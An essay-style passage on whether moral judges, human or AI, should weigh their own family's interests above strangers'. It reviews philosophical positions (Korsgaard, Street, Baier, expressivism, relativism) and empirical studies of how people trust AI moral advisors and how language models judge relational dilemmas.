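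Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues that the "asystematicity" of truth counts against personalised advisors and also limits general ones. Roughly, this means that the truths in a subject may not fit together into a single system. If that holds for ethics, a program that turns a user's scattered answers into consistent rules might discard something true. Ruth may be right that she owes her brother a reply to his letter, and also right that strangers matter as much as he does, without any rule that connects the two. A general advisor would have similar trouble, since it couldn't work out what siblings owe each other from what it had learned about strangers.

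### Decisions that call for feeling

In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler asks what would follow if such systems became much better than this. She imagines artificial moral agents that understand morality and respond to moral reasons but have no conscious experience. She argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that this combination is possible, though she didn't think the systems of the time came close to it. One might think that it should then make no difference to us whether a human being or an artificial agent makes a moral decision.

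Semler thinks that for some decisions it matters whether the judge can feel. In one example, Mel's car has broken down and she wants to jump the queue at the garage because her cat is ill at home. The mechanic has to weigh her request against other customers' claims, and as long as he does this well, it hardly matters whether he can feel anything. In another, a commander must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks we have reason to want a human being to make this decision, even if an artificial commander would consider exactly the same facts.

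She gives two reasons for the difference. Human beings have interests and rights of their own, and she assumes that an agent without consciousness has none. Human beings also feel emotions, whereas the artificial agent would have at most their cognitive side. It could know that Eleanor was frightened without feeling fear for her. As a result, it couldn't share an equal and reciprocal relationship with her, or feel guilty if it sent her to her death for a bad reason.

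Some philosophers reply that an agent can have everything useful about guilt without the feeling. A company that has spilled oil can admit fault, pay compensation and reform itself. Semler grants this, but she thinks people also want somebody to feel terrible about the oil, and the company itself can't.

She applies the argument to juries as well. A defendant is entitled to a jury of his peers, perhaps partly because each juror could one day be a defendant too, which an artificial juror never could. She thinks the answer for doctors depends on the case. A patient may not mind who reads a single scan, but may want a doctor who can feel the gravity of the situation during a long illness.

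None of this shows that an unfeeling judge would misunderstand relationships. Semler assumes that the artificial agent is fully competent, and says in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025) that her view doesn't depend on humans making better moral decisions. Her reasons concern who should hold certain roles, and they would also count against a human commander who felt nothing. A parent who only wants a second opinion about the dose is more like Mel than Eleanor, but one who wants somebody to share the burden of the decision has a reason to ask a person.

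Lott and Hasselberger's *With Friends Like These* (2025) adds a reason to think that present AI systems have never been in a friendship. Lott and Hasselberger argue that you can't be a friend to a chatbot, because friends want each other to flourish for their own sake and a chatbot has no good of its own that anyone could want for it. This is in addition to the usual argument that a chatbot can't be your friend because it doesn't care about you.

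If chatbots cannot have friendships, and only people inside a friendship can know what it is worth, then no chatbot knows. But the second claim is doubtful even for human judges. A language model also has more testimony to draw on than any human judge, since it learns from an enormous amount of text by people who have had friends, quarrelled with them and lost them. This testimony may be lopsided, because people probably write more about friendships in trouble than about ones going well.

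### Predicting, describing and weighing

"Understanding relationships" covers several abilities, including predicting how people will feel and giving their interests the right weight, and a judge might have one without the others. A con artist can predict very well how a lonely widow will feel about a phone call while giving her interests no weight. A kind uncle may care about his niece as much as he should but have no idea why she is crying.

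Predicting what people feel is the easiest ability to test. Researchers could ask pairs of friends or relatives to say privately how they would react to events such as a cancelled visit or a loan, then have the judge guess their answers from a description of the relationship. They could compare the judge's accuracy with that of strangers and of people who know the pair well. The test should include unusual relationships, because a judge who knows only what siblings feel on average will do well with most siblings but may not guess that a particular woman would be relieved if her brother never wrote again.

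One could test whether a judge describes people's claims correctly by changing one fact at a time. Suppose Ruth once promised her brother the money, or her friend lent her the same sum when she was ill. A competent judge should notice the new claim and say who holds it and who would have a complaint if Ruth ignored it. The people in the case could then correct the description, as Benhabib would want. Answers about the promise are easy to mark because everybody agrees that a promise creates a claim. But to mark an answer about ten years in a shared bedroom, one must decide whether a shared childhood creates a claim of its own.

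The third ability, giving each claim its due weight, is much harder to test. One can check that the judge is consistent. Her verdict on the dose shouldn't depend on the children's names, and if she lets the parent keep it when the stranger's child would gain 80 years, she should also allow it when that child would gain 8. One can also check that she agrees with Hooker that an extra minute for one's mother isn't worth a stranger's decade. But a judge can pass these checks whether she gives the parent's own child a weight of 1 or 2.

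Suppose the first of these judges predicts exactly how the parent would feel after giving the dose away, and explains their child's possible complaint so well that the child's family thank her. She then says the parent should give the dose away. A partialist will think she failed to understand what she described, while an impartialist will think she understood it perfectly. Asking more questions about what parents feel wouldn't settle which of them is right.

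## How people and AI systems judge favouring one's own

Psychologists can study what people think of a parent who keeps the medicine or gives it away, though people's opinions don't settle what the parent ought to do. They usually describe a person who helps either someone close or a stranger, and ask participants how much they would trust that person. More recently, researchers have put similar cases to language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt.

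### Good friends and good leaders

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, review earlier experiments on people. In 2020 McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young found that participants rated someone who helped a stranger instead of a relative as less good and less trustworthy than someone who did the opposite. Hughes had found the same pattern in 2017, even when helping strangers would clearly do more good. In a 2022 experiment by Law, Campbell and Gaesser, one person gave money to save the life of a stranger abroad, and another spent it on a dream holiday for their terminally ill child. Participants tended to think the donor had the worse character.

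McManus's participants objected to leaving a relative without help, not to helping a stranger. When nobody had to choose between the two, they thought better of someone who helped a stranger than of someone who helped a relative, presumably because helping a relative is the least one would expect.

How people judge someone who is impartial also depends on that person's role. In a 2018 study by Everett and colleagues, participants thought that someone who wanted to do the most good overall, even at the expense of those close to them, would make a worse friend but a better political leader. In 2021 Everett and a larger group tested the finding about leaders with about 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. One question was whether a country should give medicine to its own citizens first or send it wherever in the world it would do the most good. Participants placed more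 trust in leaders who favoured the second option, both in what they said and in how they behaved.

Mozi expected even his critics to leave their families with an impartial caretaker. These results suggest that most people would choose a loyal friend instead, but would agree with him that rulers should be impartial. The finding about medicine is awkward for David Miller's view that we owe more to our compatriots than to foreigners, since national leaders are the people we would most expect to act on that duty.

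Otherwise, the experiments fit both sides of the philosophical dispute fairly well. A partialist will say that participants recognise what friends owe each other. Hooker could say that they have learned good rules, under which friends should be partial and officials impartial. Godwin could say that people naturally prefer friends who are biased in their favour, which is no more evidence about right and wrong than a football fan's preference for a biased referee.

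### Advice from people and machines

An advisor is neither a friend nor a ruler, so it is less obvious how impartial people want one to be. Myers and Everett ran four studies on advisors with 2,604 people in Britain, but only the second, with 1,030 people, tested impartial helping. The others tested harming one person to save more, as when someone in hiding must smother a baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the group. Utilitarians accept both impartial helping and this kind of harm, but ordinary people who accept one are only slightly more likely to accept the other. A participant who distrusts an advisor for recommending smothering the baby may therefore not object to an advisor who weighs everyone's interests equally.

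The second study included two dilemmas about helping. In one, Janet, an engineer, has planned a week of building houses for a charity, but her mother is stuck at home after an operation and feels lonely. In the other, Simon has saved some money and can give it to a charity that prevents malaria or to a fund for a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants first gave their own opinion and then read an advisor's recommendation. The advisor either appealed to the greater good or said that we have special duties to those close to us. Some participants read that their advisors were human experts, and others read that their advisors were AI systems.

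About 67 percent preferred to help the mother or the schoolchild, 22 percent preferred the greater good, and the rest were unsure. On the dilemmas about harm, opinion was almost evenly split. Across both kinds of dilemma, participants trusted the utilitarian advisors less than the others, and AI advisors less than human ones. The gap in trust between AI and human advisors was about 0.29 on a standardised scale, which Myers and Everett call small to medium and which is roughly the size they had designed the study to detect.

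They then allowed for whether each participant agreed with the advice. In the dilemmas about harm, people still trusted the utilitarian less. In the dilemmas about helping, the difference disappeared, which suggests that participants distrusted the impartial advisor because they disagreed with the advice, and not because it made the advisor seem cold. (The paper's table for this result gives an F statistic of 74 beside a p-value of .861. Those two figures can't describe the same test, so the result needs checking.)

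The dilemmas about helping are a rough measure of partiality. Simon's malaria donation would, according to the advisor, save many children's lives, while the guide dog would help one child, so even someone who gave the schoolchild ten times the weight of a stranger might choose the malaria charity. The schoolchild is also only a classmate of Simon's son, so participants who chose the dog may have done so because they could easily picture the child, not because they felt a duty to someone close. Janet's case is closer to the philosophers' examples because it involves her own mother.

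Participants expected AI advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones. In the last study, 377 people saw how four unnamed advisors had answered three versions of a dilemma about killing a colleague to stop a bomb. Asked which advisor was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 percent picked the one who always recommended the killing. A parent who asked a chatbot about the medicine might therefore expect it to recommend giving the medicine away, and discount the answer.

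But people may follow a model's advice even if they say they don't trust it, so what models recommend still matters. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. When participants talked to a real model, neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they thought it was affected how much it persuaded them. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons could put people off.

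### When a friend has done wrong

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models on a modern version of the stolen sheep case. In each scenario, someone witnessed an offence by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The offences were fraud, burglary and assault, at four levels of seriousness. The mildest fraud was adding $20 to a travel expense, and the worst assault put the victim in hospital.

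The researchers asked three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the offence, whether people do report it, and whether "you" report it. Four levels of seriousness and four of closeness make 16 combinations. Each combination had 27 wordings and three questions, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

When asked what is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90 percent across the 16 combinations. The models predicted that people would report about half the time on average, and less often for friends and family. When asked what they would do themselves, the models said they would report in more than 90 percent of cases on average.

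OpenAI's o3-mini considered a case in which someone saw their best friend break into a house and take the valuables. It predicted that people wouldn't report the friend, and mentioned loyalty and the fear of betraying a friend. But it judged that reporting the friend was right, because "Personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act when witnessing criminal activity."

A high reporting rate doesn't show that a model weighs everyone's interests equally. If the offender would lose his job for the $20 expense, someone who weighed everybody's interests equally might well keep quiet, whether he was her father or a stranger. A strict follower of rules would report him in either case. Detecting partiality requires comparing the reporting rates for the stranger and the father. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* found a difference in all six models, with reporting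 rates falling as the relationship became closer, even when the question was what is right. A median above 0.9 can hide this, because up to half of the combinations could be lower.

Even that difference doesn't prove that the models gave the father extra weight. Reporting one's own father does more damage than reporting a stranger because it may also wreck the relationship between parent and child. Someone who weighed everyone's interests equally would count that damage too.

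The researchers think the gap between the models' predictions and their choices could make the models' advice seem detached from how people reason and act. They suggest that giving loyalty little weight may suit some cultures better than others. But predicting one thing and recommending another is not inconsistent. A doctor can predict that most patients won't finish their antibiotics and still tell them to. People may also fail to report their friends while believing that they should, in which case the models' predictions reflect a human weakness that their choices don't repeat.

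It would help to know what people think is right in these cases, but the comparison with human judgment used only four annotators and 80 cases. According to the paper, the annotators had to say whether someone *should* report each offence, yet the researchers used their answers to check the models' predictions of what people *do*.

### When a friend needs help

In a study of 22 models, the close person is instead the one who needs help. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, and changed one detail at a time. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The relational version changes "a group of hostages" to "your family". The consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and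 further crimes, and an emotional version adds the hostages' terrified screams.

Sauter and Schirmer asked each model about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers. They measured the effect of a change as

shift = (share of answers that break the rule after the change) − (share before it)

If a model chose to kill the leader in 40 percent of its answers about unknown hostages and 45 percent of those about family, the shift would be 0.05.

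Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule after each kind of change. Across the 22 models, the average shift was about 0.10 for consequences and 0.05 for relationships, based on the company averages Sauter and Schirmer give for the 108 dilemmas that had all three versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, reacting more to emotions and relationships than to consequences.

They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Participants shifted most when the change concerned relationships, by 0.122 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.19), and least when it concerned consequences, by 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13). These intervals overlap, and the order could easily be different in another sample. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people respond mainly to relationships and AI systems to consequences. Most participants were young Europeans, and they were instructed to go with their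 gut feeling, which may have favoured family over calculation.

The consequentialist version also gives the reader a new reason to act, because killing the gang's leader does more good if the gang will commit further crimes. Someone who weighs everyone equally ought to be more willing to do it. The relational version shouldn't change her willingness if the number of hostages stays the same, because unknown hostages have families too. The relational shift is therefore the better sign of partiality, and both the people and the average model showed one.

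The size of the relational shift depended on the rule. Averaged across the models, it was 0.157 for dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure but only 0.041 for those about killing. Most partialists would approve of this difference, since they would let a husband spoil a stranger's evening to help his wife but would not let him pull off the stranger's life jacket.

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas, four of them about the director of a hospital whose own son has COVID-19. In one, he can take his son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some dilemmas but not others, depending on the details. The cases about the son don't isolate partiality, because someone who refuses to unplug the son may think that fathers should protect their sons or that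 nobody should kill one patient to save five. The director is also in the position of the pharmacist whose child is on the ward, so most partialists would want a colleague to decide.

### Why the two sets of results look different

The whistleblower study makes models look impartial, and Sauter and Schirmer's makes them look slightly partial. The table compares the two.

| | *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* | Sauter and Schirmer |
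|---|---|---|
| The close person | has committed an offence | needs help |
| The partial choice | keep quiet | break a rule to help |
| OpenAI models | o3-mini, GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 |
| Anthropic models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Google models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | none |
| DeepSeek models | V3.1 | LLM 7B, V3, V3.1 |
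| Alibaba models | Qwen3 30B Thinking | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B |
| Meta models | none | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Mistral models and versions of them | none | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenHermes 2.5, Zephyr |

The close person's role probably explains a good deal. Keeping quiet after a brother has beaten somebody up differs from breaking a rule to save him, because the victim also has a claim. Many partialists would report him. They think a sister owes her brother special care, which might include finding him a lawyer, but not help in escaping punishment for a serious assault. A model's recommendation to report him is therefore as consistent with Cottingham's partialism as with Godwin's impartialism.

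The studies also used different kinds of cases. Most people agree that one should report a serious crime, whereas Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas without an obvious answer. The same influence changes the percentages much more when answers are evenly split. Suppose that telling a model the offender is a relative halves the odds that it recommends reporting him. If the model started at 50 percent, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the rate falls to 33 percent. If it started at 95 percent, the odds fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, and the rate falls only to about 90 percent. A reader who looked only at the percentages would think the relationship mattered much less in the second case, even though it had the same effect on the odds.

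Once this is taken into account, the two sets of results are quite compatible. In both, a close relationship shifted the models' answers towards loyalty but usually did not determine them.

It is harder to say whether newer systems behave the same way, because all the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more, so there is no single trend to extrapolate.

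### Turning partiality up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also changed how much relationships mattered to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining it. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They used them as follows:

1. Give the model both versions of a dilemma, one about strangers and one about family, and subtract the first set of activations from the second.
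2. Average these differences over many dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which mentioning family made the model readier to break the rule.
3. While the model answers a new dilemma, add a multiple of this average to its activations.

A positive multiple made the model more responsive to the relationship, and a negative one made it less responsive. A large enough negative multiple pushed its answers the other way. The change lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by about one to three percentage points. Instructions in the prompt also worked, but less predictably.

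Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need a low setting and a personal assistant a higher one, much as people want different things from a leader and a friend. An adjustable setting also makes it hard to treat a model's verdicts as evidence about morality. If an engineer can make the same model's verdicts favour family more or less by changing one number, its answer about how much family matters partly reflects the engineer's choice.

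Developers also shape their models through training, and some publish the standards they aim for. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for, such as its users, from other people whose interests it should still take into account. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but it doesn't represent them. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, told models to help developers and users achieve their goals and to consider benefits and harms to a wide range of other people, including the general public. Later versions tell models to put OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

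Both companies want their models to take the user's side, within limits that protect everyone else, rather than treat users and strangers exactly alike. A solicitor takes her client's side in much the same way. An impartialist can easily defend this arrangement because everyone can have a model on their side, just as everyone can have a solicitor.

These standards cover how a model should treat its user, but the parent in the medicine case wants to know how to treat two children. A model loyal to the parent could help the parent keep the dose, as the parent wants, or say frankly that the stranger's child would gain more. Both children are third parties to the conversation, so loyalty to the parent doesn't settle whether the parent's own child should count for more.

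### Whether a model's outlook rubs off

A model that always answered such questions the same way might gradually change what its users believe. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to reason from moral rules and the other as a utilitarian. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed all 20 with one of the two models and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without help.

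Lyu and colleagues scored the answers by a method called process dissociation, which is meant to separate concern for rules from concern for results. The usual version of it compares two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, harming somebody would do more good than harm, and in the other it wouldn't. Let *a* be the share of cases in which a person rejects the harm when it would do more good, and *b* the share when it wouldn't. Then:

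- utilitarian score = *b* − *a*
- rule-based score = *a* / (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects 90% of harms that do no good overall and 60% of harms that do has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a rule-based score of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Someone who rejects 90% of both kinds has a utilitarian score of 0, because she rejects harms equally often whether or not they do good overall.

People who talked to the utilitarian model became more utilitarian, and those who talked to the rule-based model moved towards rules. Each group's score for the other approach hardly changed. Two weeks later both effects were still there, though the shift towards rules had weakened somewhat. The groups' utilitarian scores then differed by 0.73 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77 percent of those who had talked to the utilitarian model were more utilitarian than the average person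 in the other group.

No group discussed the dilemmas with a neutral model, or with nobody. But thinking about the cases again can't easily explain why each group moved towards its own model. A more serious doubt is whether people had changed their principles or just remembered their decisions about these particular dilemmas, since the final test seems to have used the same 20. Lyu and colleagues thought two weeks was long enough to limit this. Their second experiment gives some further support for a change in principles, because the shifts in moral outlook also affected how people judged social and political policies.

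These models differed on harming people for the greater good, and neither advocated for family or for strangers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a year of conversations with an impartial model would make parents more willing to give the medicine away. They might resist more strongly when their own children were involved. But Landes and colleagues found that people take a model's advice in everyday dilemmas even when its reasons are not very good, and most choices between one's family and a stranger are everyday ones, such as whether to visit a lonely mother or keep a promise to build houses.

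## Whether equal weighing is an improvement under every account of morality

If talking to a model can change what a parent believes about the dose, it matters whether the change is an improvement. A developer might say that a parent who learns to weigh both children equally has become more impartial, and is therefore a better judge. But a judge can become more impartial in at least four ways:

1. She gets rid of hidden biases, which are influences she doesn't know about and wouldn't defend, such as preferring the child with the sweeter photograph.
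2. She treats like cases alike, so her verdicts differ only where she can point to a difference that matters.
3. She takes notice of everyone affected, including people who are easy to forget.
4. She gives the same interest the same weight, whoever has it.

A parent can make the first three improvements without the fourth. Suppose she admits to herself that she gives her own child's years a weight of 2, would let any other parent do the same, and has thought hard about what 8 years would mean to the stranger's child. She still compares 10 with 8 and keeps the dose.

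Whether a weight of 1 would make her a better judge depends partly on what moral judgments are. Realists and expressivists give different answers, and constructivists disagree among themselves. Kantian constructivists think that deciding what to do commits anyone to certain moral principles, while Humean constructivists think a person's commitments depend on what she already values. Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the norms of some group.

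| Account | No hidden bias | Like cases alike | Noticing everyone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Usually better | Necessary for always being right | Better if they all matter | Better only if morality in fact requires them |
| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | Better | Better | Better, since each person has claims | Supports equal standing, but not adding up benefits |
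| Humean constructivism (Street) | Better by the valuer's own standards | Better by the valuer's own standards | Depends on what the valuer values | Depends on what the valuer values |
| Expressivism (Blackburn, Gibbard) | A moral verdict most people share | A moral verdict most people share | A moral verdict many people share | A moral verdict partialists reject |
| Relativism (Harman, Wong) | Depends on the group's norms | Depends on the group's norms | Depends on the norms, perhaps within limits | Depends on the group's norms |

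### What realism leaves open

For a moral realist, the better judge gets more moral questions right. Hidden biases usually make her less reliable because they let irrelevant things, such as a child's photograph, affect who she thinks should get the dose. If she overlooks a child whose interests matter, she will also misjudge what she owes that child.

Becoming more consistent could make a judge's decisions worse. Two cases that are alike in every relevant way can't have different right answers, so a judge who decides them differently must be wrong at least once. But if she now decides half of such cases correctly, and then adopts a rule that gets them all wrong, she will be consistent and make more mistakes than before.

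Realism alone doesn't determine the correct weights. The parent who gives her own child a weight of 2 is making a mistake if morality requires equal weighing, but if she owes her child more, she would be mistaken to use a weight of 1. Sidgwick and Ross both believed in self-evident moral truths, but Sidgwick thought one of them was that we should aim at everyone's good, while Ross thought we have separate duties to particular people.

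A realist could also accept Keller's point that equal value needn't call for the same response from everyone. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* argues that robust realism about value is compatible with people properly responding to it differently, sometimes in ways that can't be reconciled even in principle. If that is right, the parent and a doctor with no tie to either child could choose to send the dose to different children without either misjudging what a child's life is worth.

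### Korsgaard on standing and sums

Korsgaard gives more support to impartiality. She argues that we couldn't value anything without valuing ourselves, and that we must then value the humanity of other people too. The difficult step is from oneself to others, and her best-known argument for it relies on the idea that reasons are public. In *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, De Maagt (2018) agrees with critics of that argument but finds a different one in an early paper of Korsgaard's and in her recent work.

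If some version of this succeeds, a judge who overlooks the stranger's child, or decides against the child because of a photograph, fails to respect someone she is committed to respecting, whether or not she cares about strangers. This explains the first three "better" entries in Korsgaard's row. But Korsgaard rejects the further step of inferring that if everyone has the same standing, everyone's benefits should count equally in a sum.

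In *The Reasons We Can Share*, first published in 1993, Korsgaard complained that even opponents of utilitarianism tend to accept its assumption that the business of morality is to bring something about. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), a draft of part of a book, she argues that whatever is good must be good *for someone*. In her example, Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. If some chocolate were moved from Adam to Bella, he would have 5 and she would have 9, so the total would rise from 12 to 14. Korsgaard thinks the higher total is no reason to move the chocolate, because the move would be better for Bella and worse for Adam, and there is no such person as "Adam+Bella" for whom it would be better overall.

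It may be possible to add up relations. A debt is always owed to someone, but an accountant can still total what a company owes to different people. Korsgaard could answer that this total matters to the company because it has to pay it, whereas nobody receives the total of Adam's and Bella's happiness. A utilitarian will say that a total can matter morally even if nobody receives it, which is roughly their original disagreement with Korsgaard.

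Korsgaard does allow judges to *compare* benefits to different people. If one person needs rescuing and thousands of others would enjoy a piece of chocolate, we should save the life, because that person has a greater claim on our help than any one of the others. So she could say that a bystander with a dose to give away has more reason to help a child who would gain 8 years than one who would gain 5. But suppose the dose could be divided among five children who would gain 2 years each. Korsgaard would presumably compare the 8 years with each child's 2 years separately, and help the one child. Equal weighing would favour the five.

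When one life is at stake on one side and five on the other, she says that "Taurek is right". She thinks even the idea that lives have *equal value* is a mistake, since it suggests that one life could replace another, as one ten-pound note can replace another. In Kant's terms, this gives people a price instead of a dignity.

Her view also doesn't clearly rule out the parent's partiality. In discussing duties to people who don't exist yet, she argues that we can owe something to a person *as* someone in a certain relationship to us. Parents, for example, can owe duties to their children, whoever those children turn out to be. She doesn't say how a parent's duty to her own child compares with a stranger's claim to help, so her argument doesn't by itself settle what the parent should do with the dose.

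### Valuers, attitudes and groups

In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) proposed that constructivists should start from the "practical standpoint", roughly the point of view of someone who values things. On this approach, a normative claim is true if it follows from that point of view (Schwartz and Velasco 2019). Street is a Humean, so for her what follows depends on the particular values a person starts with.

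A hidden bias is a fault by the valuer's own standards, because by definition she wouldn't defend it. If she judges two cases differently but can't find a difference between them that she cares about, she has reason to correct that too. But her own standards may give her no reason to take notice of strangers. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Nothing he values gives him a reason to help them, however clearly he notices their pain.

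Most people aren't like Caligula, and the parent in the medicine case probably cares about the stranger's child to some extent. If she also believes deep down that all children should count the same, and keeps the dose only because she fears losing her daughter, equal weighing would be an improvement for her. But if her special concern for her daughter survives all the reflection she can give it, equal weighing would take her further from what she values. The true answer could therefore differ for two parents who face the same choice and know the same facts. Kantians find this hard to accept, because they think morality applies to people regardless of what they want.

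Expressivists deny that the parent's answer becomes true by following from her values. *Moral Point of View* (Bloomfield 2019) quotes Gibbard's view that to think an act morally reprehensible is to accept norms that prescribe guilt for the person who does it and resentment from others. Someone who condemns the parent for keeping the dose accepts norms under which the parent should feel guilty and the stranger's family may resent her. A partialist accepts norms under which the parent should feel guilty if she gives the dose away.

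Calling equal weighing "better" is a moral verdict of the same kind, which doesn't make it insincere or arbitrary. Simon Blackburn, another expressivist, has tried to explain how people whose moral judgments express attitudes can still speak of moral truth and worry that they are mistaken. On his view, when a woman thinks she may be wrong about the dose, she means, roughly, that she might change her mind if her outlook improved, perhaps because she learned more or became more sympathetic. But she has to rely on her existing values to decide what would improve it. An impartialist and a partialist might both want her to become more sympathetic but disagree about whether she should feel as much sympathy for the stranger's child as for her own.

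An expressivist who recommends less bias, more consistency or noticing people is also expressing what she approves of, though far more people will agree with her than when she recommends equal weighing.

Relativists such as Gilbert Harman and David Wong tie moral truth to groups. In a society that lived by Godwin's principles, a parent who learned to weigh all children equally would become a better judge by that society's standards, but in most actual societies she would become a worse one. Relativists have to say the same about the weaker improvements, so noticing slaves would not be better judgment by the standards of a group whose norms ignored them. Wong can partly avoid this because, as Bloomfield notes, he limits acceptable norms by what morality is for, which includes coordinating people's lives and ordering each person's motives. A code that ignores half the people it governs will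 probably do badly at coordination. But coordination hardly requires parents to weigh all children equally, and a code that demanded it might do badly at ordering their motives. An expressivist, unlike a relativist, can call equal weighing better without adding "relative to our norms", and can mean this to apply to people whose norms are different.

### The moral point of view

Kurt Baier thought that equality was part of what makes a judgment *moral* at all, not just one moral commitment among others. According to Nielsen's *Moral Point of View Theories* (1999), Baier argued that people take the moral point of view when they regard a group's rules as governing people who are "equally important 'centres' of cravings, impulses, desires, needs, aims and aspirations". On this view, a moral conviction is justified if everyone who honestly took the moral point of view, reasoned clearly and knew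 the relevant facts would agree with it.

This is probably the best argument that equal weighing has a special status. Suppose you ask a man whether a painting is beautiful and he answers that his brother painted it. He has changed the subject rather than given a weak aesthetic reason. An impartialist can say that the parent also changes the subject when she says "but she's *my* daughter". We understand why this matters to her, but we asked what she ought to do from a moral point of view. If that point of view has equal weights built in, then all five accounts of moral judgment are accounts of judgments made from it, and equal weighing is an improvement under every one of them. *Evaluating from a point of view* (1972) notes that on theories of this kind an egoist has no moral principles, by definition. A strict follower of such a theory might say that giving extra weight to one's daughter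 isn't a moral principle either.

The argument depends on what Baier's equality involves. Gert (2005), in *Baier, Kurt (1917–)*, explains that Baier wanted moral rules to be for the good of everyone alike, but that his examples are rules against such things as killing, torture and cheating. Baier didn't think morality requires the act with the best consequences. A parent who keeps her own medicine breaks none of these rules. She can also argue that a rule letting all parents put their children first is good for everyone alike. So even if Baier is right, morality may require only that its rules be justified impartially, a requirement that Hooker and Scanlon combine with a good deal of partiality.

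Other critics think Baier described one morality and called it the moral point of view. Nielsen, who once held a similar theory and grew more ambivalent about it, reports the complaint that Baier's account fits modern liberal societies but not Aristotle, the Icelandic sagas or many other cultures. Baier would have to say that caste societies have no morality at all, when it seems more natural to say they have a bad one. Nielsen suggests that defenders could accept this limit and offer the theory as an account of what liberals are committed to. That would still be useful to liberals, but it would no longer show that a partialist from another tradition is talking about something other than morality.

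Partialists can also offer a different account of the moral point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Hume's observation that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks "the language of self-love", while a man who calls someone vicious expects everybody to agree with him. A partialist who says that a father was vicious to neglect his son expects agreement from strangers as well as from the boy's relatives. This is enough to separate moral judgments from private preferences, and it doesn't require equal weights. (It doesn't require much equality of any kind. As the encyclopedia points out, an elitist might sincerely expect everyone to agree that the powerful should have more rights than other people.)

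In *Ethical credentials of partiality* (1997), Cottingham accepts a kind of equality in which perhaps everyone could be special, since everyone is at least potentially somebody's relative, friend or neighbour. A stranger's child is special in this sense, but to other people.

If an impartialist insists that "moral" means "according to equal weights", the partialist can accept that definition and still say that she owes her daughter the dose, whatever we call that obligation. She can then ask why "morality" in his sense should override it. Baier tried to explain why morality should override self-interest. Following Hobbes, he argued that life goes better for everybody if everyone accepts rules that overrule self-interest. This is a good reason to have a morality, but not specifically one of equal weights, because a society in which parents look after their own children, keep their promises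 and don't steal from the neighbours has also escaped Hobbes's war of all against all.

### Views that reject the weaker improvements

Bloomfield explains why some people don't accept even the three weaker improvements. On what he calls a descriptive account, a person's morality is any set of principles that they can live by and treat as having final authority, so both Gandhi and Hitler had one. On a normative account, the principles must also meet some substantial requirement, such as concern for others. He thinks descriptive accounts have an advantage, because they don't exclude an opponent's view before anyone has argued against it.

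One opponent is the "ethical solipsist", who always does what is best for himself but wants everybody else to be honest and kind because that makes them easier to exploit. He treats like cases differently and sees nothing wrong with it. A more sympathetic example is the existentialist. In Sartre's story, a student must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He might decide that *he* has to stay without believing that anyone else in his position would have to. Bloomfield mentions Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that Hare begged the question against existentialists by building universalizability into moral language.

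Some people reject even the search for hidden bias, at least in the form philosophers usually recommend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes feminist critics who reject the standard of impartiality because it hides important knowledge that women have. They appear to be rejecting impartiality for not being impartial enough, but they can avoid this paradox if they are attacking a particular method of being impartial, as Benhabib does. Stroud's view that friends should be slow to believe bad things about each other is harder to reconcile with freedom from bias. A defender of a caste system may also see no need to notice the people at the bottom.

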